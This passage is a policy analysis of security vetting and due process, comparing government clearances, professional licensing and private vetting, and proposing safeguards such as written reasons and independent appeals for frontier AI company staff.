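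Federal employees can usually challenge a dismissal before an independent board. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board could check whether Egan's job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper steps, but not whether the Navy was right to deny him one. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, that granting one means predicting how someone will behave, and that outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess that prediction. It also quoted an earlier court's description of these decisions as "an inexact science at best".

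Inexact predictions seem like a good reason for more review, not less. The Court's stronger argument is that an agency responsible for protecting a secret should have the final say on whom to trust with it. The Court added that judges hold back unless Congress tells them otherwise, so Congress could allow fuller review. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a paper for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argues that the case was originally about what Congress meant in a statute, and that officials have since used it to claim sweeping powers for the president.

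Lower courts have often read *Egan* broadly. In *Dorfmont v. P Brown C* (1990), the federal appeals court covering California refused to review a clearance revocation that a hearing examiner and an appeals board had already considered. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (2024), Judge Gregory Katsas applied the same rule to an FBI employee who had lost his clearance after failing three polygraphs. Lee said the real reasons were his race, national origin and protected speech, but the court held that *Egan* barred even those claims. *Webster v. Doe*, another Supreme Court case from 1988, left some room for constitutional claims. A Department of Justice brief describes a court that relied on *Webster* to consider whether the clearance criteria were too vague, but refused to review the clearance decision itself.

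### What a doctor can demand

A doctor who may lose her licence has stronger protections than an engineer who may lose a clearance. The table compares typical American procedures, which vary between states and agencies.

| | Doctor facing loss of a licence | Contractor's engineer facing refusal or loss of a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Yes | Yes, as far as secrecy allows |
| Questioning witnesses | Yes | Usually, but not some confidential sources |
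| Burden of proof | The board must prove misconduct | The government must support disputed facts; the engineer must then show that clearing her is safe |
| First appeal | Usually to a court | To a board within the Defense Department |
| Review by a judge | Yes, though judges defer to the medical board | Not of the merits |
| Work during the case | Usually continues unless the board sees urgent danger | Classified work often stops at once |

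Federal employees have their own appeal routes, usually a written reply and a meeting with an official, followed by a panel within the agency.

The table makes medical licensing look slightly more protective than it is, because it describes doctors who already hold a licence. Applicants must prove their own fitness, as would-be lawyers do. The clearance system treats applicants and existing holders much more alike, even though someone who has held a clearance for 20 years may have built a career on it.

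An engineer vetted privately by an AI company may have fewer rights than one who holds a professional license or a government clearance. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason or a hearing, so a government clearance would protect her better in this respect. But a company can promise its staff reasons and an appeal in their contracts, and a court could enforce that promise.

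### Background questions at a space laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory builds robotic spacecraft for NASA, and its staff work for the California Institute of Technology. In 2007 the laboratory told them that anyone who did not complete a government background check by October would lose access and face dismissal. Twenty-eight employees sued. All had low-risk jobs, many had worked there for decades, and none had ever gone through such a check.

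They objected to two forms. On one, they had to say whether they had used illegal drugs in the past year and, if so, what treatment or counselling they had received. The other went to their referees and former landlords, who were asked for any "adverse information" about matters such as their finances, drinking and "mental or emotional stability". A list that had briefly appeared on the laboratory's internal website suggested that adultery might count against them if it exposed them to blackmail.

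In the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration et al. v. Nelson et al* (2011), all eight justices who took part sided with the government. The majority assumed that the Constitution protects some privacy of personal information, but found the government's background-check questions reasonable for an employer and similar to those millions of private companies ask. The government did not have to show that each question was necessary. The question about drug treatment could help employees, because officials counted treatment in their favour.

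The majority also relied on the Privacy Act, which limits the records that federal agencies may keep about people and generally forbids them to disclose those records without consent. The act does not cover an AI company's own files. The US Constitution does not limit a private employer's questions either, although the right to privacy in California's constitution does bind private companies. An AI company that copied the government's questions would therefore not be bound by the Privacy Act protections that the Court relied on, but it could provide much of the same protection by deleting answers after a fixed period and keeping them away from managers.

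### California's reporting act

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act gives people some of the protection that Greene lacked. An employer that hires an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life must tell that person in writing what the inquiry will cover and get their written permission. The person can ask for a copy of the report. If a company violates their rights, they can sue for their losses or $10,000, whichever is greater.

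Some counter-intelligence specialists consider this an obstacle. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that the act can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence, because a counter-intelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate", Just Security reports. A spy who reads the report learns what the company knows, and his handlers can better prepare the next applicant. Even telling him about the inquiry beforehand may give him time to hide an account or coach a referee.

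The act's notice and permission rules do not apply when an employer investigates suspected misconduct, and a reporting firm can generally withhold the names of the people it interviewed. The duty to share a report also does not cover a company's own investigators, although the company may have to hand over any public records they collect. A frontier AI company that has hired former intelligence officers can therefore avoid the duty to share an assessment by having them write it.

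Candidates also have good reason to want a copy of their report. Investigators can confuse two engineers called Wei Zhang, or describe an old conference dinner as a secret meeting. Most people flagged by a check will be harmless, so most who read their reports will do so to correct errors rather than to learn how to fool investigators.

Just Security suggests two ways to reduce the conflict. The government could keep the sensitive intelligence and send the company only a recommendation, or Congress could override the California rules for a defined group of sensitive AI jobs. The first would put the engineer in a position much like Greene's, because her future would depend on a secret file. The second would be safer if Congress replaced the right to a copy with a right to a summary of the facts. A company could then tell a candidate that it had found a payment from a foreign ministry without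 revealing how.

### Fear of asking for help

Questions about mental health may leave a company less safe if they discourage troubled staff from seeing a doctor. Egan's case gives staff some reason to worry, since the Navy used his own account of his drinking and treatment against him. To reassure applicants, the US government narrowed the mental-health question on its main clearance form in 2016, so that most people who have only seen a counsellor can answer no. The Defense Department has also said that in about 5.4 million clearance decisions between 2012 and 2020, it refused or revoked only 62 clearances for psychological reasons alone.

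That figure should reassure most people, but it leaves out anyone who withdrew during a long delay or avoided treatment to keep their record clean. An engineer deciding whether to see a therapist may also give more weight to a colleague's bad experience than to a government statistic.

The best argument for asking about mental health treatment is the case of Bruce Ivins, whose treatment records the Army never followed up. But asking may lead people to stop seeing doctors, which would leave employers with no records to check. Ivins told a counsellor about his plan to poison someone, and he might have told nobody if he had expected his commander to find out.

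Under American disability law, an employer may not ask about an applicant's health before making a job offer, and may ask existing staff about theirs only when the inquiry is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An AI company could probably justify such questions more easily for the 40 people who can copy its model weights than for its recruiters. Even for those 40, it could have an outside psychologist report only whether each person is fit for the work, without disclosing a diagnosis.

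### The hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer

Vetting can also punish people for their opinions. The best-known example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. Its charges covered his Communist friends and relatives as well as his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

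Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and an opponent of Oppenheimer in that debate, chose the panel that heard the case. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and reported them to Strauss. The commission's lawyer could use secret files that the defence could not see. In the spring of 1954 the panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

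Strauss's side had a real case, because Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had told security officers an invented story about an attempt to obtain secrets for the Soviet Union. Adjudicators today would treat such a lie very seriously. The commission's majority said it relied on his dishonesty and his associations, not on his advice about the bomb. A fair panel might have reached the same result, but because his opponent ran the process, nobody can be sure that his advice played no part.

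In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, annulled the decision to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not rule on whether he should have kept it. The correction came 55 years after his death in 1967.

### Clearances withdrawn in 2025

President Trump withdrew clearances from many opponents and critics in 2025. One was Chris Krebs, who had led the government's cyber-defence agency and had called the 2020 election secure. Trump's order of April 2025 also suspended clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked, because of their association with him. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances. Krebs resigned from the company within days.

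Other orders issued that spring targeted law firms. They directed agencies to strip lawyers at four firms of their clearances and bar them from federal buildings and government contracts, according to Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the firms in court. Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* reports that the firms had investigated or sued Trump or had ties to the Democratic Party. The order against Perkins Coie, for example, cited its work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign.

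All four firms won in the lower courts. When the government appealed, their lawyer Paul Clement said Trump had sidestepped the careful 13-step analysis that officials normally use for clearances (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*, 2026). The government's lawyer told the appeals court in May 2026 that judges could not review the revocation of a clearance even if the president's reason was someone's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026). He said the only remedies were impeachment, elections and new laws from Congress.

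The same judges heard the case of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Trump revoked his clearance in March 2025, and Judge Amir Ali restored it that December. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that Zaid's lawyer said Zaid had received no notice, investigation or chance to appeal. Judge Neomi Rao suggested that the substance of a revocation is not a matter for courts. The government has obeyed Ali's order during the appeal, but in January it left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would try to revoke the clearance again, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*.

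The appeals court still appeared to be considering both cases in late November, when Clement said the law-firm dispute could reach the Supreme Court (Simson, 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

Judges have been more willing to enforce written procedures. In July 2026 another appeals court ruled for intelligence officers whom the CIA and the intelligence director's office had tried to dismiss over temporary work on diversity programmes (Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*). The officers had no right to keep their jobs, but the agencies' rules entitled them to seek reassignment and appeal. In November all but one of the court's judges voted against rehearing the case (Varona, 2026, *4th Circ. Keeps CIA Officers' Appeal Rights In DEI Firing Suit*).

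The president's defenders can argue that someone has to decide quickly whom to trust with secrets, and that voters can remove a president but not a judge. That argument is reasonable when a spy may be at work, but much weaker when the stated reason for revoking a clearance is the work a lawyer did for a client. If AI engineers needed a federal clearance to train commercial models, a president criticised by a company's chief executive could stop much of its research by revoking its staff's clearances. This risk is a stronger reason than slow processing to leave the final decision with the companies.

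### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Companies can also use security rules against critics. NDTV reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, wrote an internal memo in 2023 called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, after an outsider broke into OpenAI, he shared the memo with some board members.

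OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. On a podcast that June, he said that the company had formally warned him after he took a memo about his security concerns to the board, and had told him when it dismissed him that the memo was a major reason. He said the leak was a paper about preparing for advanced AI that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI considered part of the paper confidential. The company told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

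No court has examined either account. Both sides agree that he raised a security concern and sent a document outside the company, but they dispute which one led to his firing. Since then, outside researchers have reached OpenAI's main code repository and a recorder has turned up in an executive conference room, which suggests he was right to worry. But an employee who is right about security can still break the rules on confidential documents. OpenAI investigated and judged him itself, so staff who believed him had good reason to keep their own warnings to themselves.

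### What whistleblower law covers

In 2024 no American law specifically protected people who warned about dangerous AI. California now has one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers or colleagues with authority to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

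The act's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices an unguarded server or a researcher such as Aschenbrenner may not qualify. The protection also does not cover anyone who sends documents to independent researchers.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects nearly all employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct to the government or to a manager. Federal law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could include misleading investors about an AI company's security. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect reports of AI security vulnerabilities throughout the United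 States, but it did not appear to have passed by early December 2026.

Suppose a company leaves a whistleblower's salary alone but takes away her access to its best model. California's courts count an action as retaliation if it materially affects an employee's job, which includes actions likely to damage her performance or chances of promotion. Losing access would probably meet that test if it left a researcher unable to run experiments. The company would say it had a security reason, and she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. If she did, California's AI law would require the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This would be much easier for a company that had written down its grounds for removing access before she spoke up.

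A whistleblower would be worse off if the government revoked her clearance than if her company cut off her access. A 2014 federal law bars agencies from revoking clearances as punishment for whistleblowing, but appeals go to officials and inspectors general, and the Supreme Court's *Egan* decision makes most courts unwilling to intervene. *Egan* doesn't cover a company's own access decisions, so she could take that whole dispute to a judge.

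### Safeguards that others have tried

Critics and reformers mostly propose five safeguards, and each has a precedent.

| Safeguard | Where someone has tried it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Clearances for contractors' staff; nuclear plants | Officials may leave out secret evidence |
| Independent appeal | Medical discipline; Britain's Security Vetting Appeals Panel | The British panel only advises, and job applicants can't use it |
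| Limits on questions | Disability law; the US clearance form since 2016 | Investigators may miss a real warning |
| Vetting staff who don't report to the person's managers | Federal background investigations, which a separate agency usually carries out | Top officials can still interfere |
| Published refusal rates | FBI checks on pathogen researchers; some US intelligence agencies in the 2010s | A rate doesn't show whether the refusals were right |

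No frontier AI company appears to have announced all five for its own staff. Written reasons would be the easiest to introduce, since the company has to know its reasons anyway. An independent appeal would take more work. Several companies could share a panel of retired judges and security specialists, who would sign confidentiality agreements and see evidence that the engineer could not. The panel would need to decide within weeks, because Greene's three-year wait did almost as much damage as the refusal.

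An appeal panel will sometimes reinstate a dangerous person. If that person could steal the weights of a powerful model, the mistake might do more harm than a dozen unfair refusals. When the panel has serious doubts about someone, it could therefore keep them away from the weights but order the company to give them other work at the same pay and to say nothing damaging to their next employer. This would not have restored Greene's career, but it would have kept his salary from falling to a quarter of what it was.

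Separating vetting from management matters most when staff criticise their employer. An executive should not choose who investigates an engineer who has complained about him, just as Strauss should not have chosen the panel that judged Oppenheimer. A company could have its head of vetting report to independent directors, who would also have to approve removing anyone's access within, say, six months of that person making a safety complaint. This would work poorly where the chief executive controls the board.

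Published refusal rates could help outsiders spot abuse, though the rates can't show whether any one decision was fair. If a company usually withdrew access from two people a year but withdrew it from nine in the month after staff signed an open letter, journalists and regulators would know to ask whether the company was retaliating.
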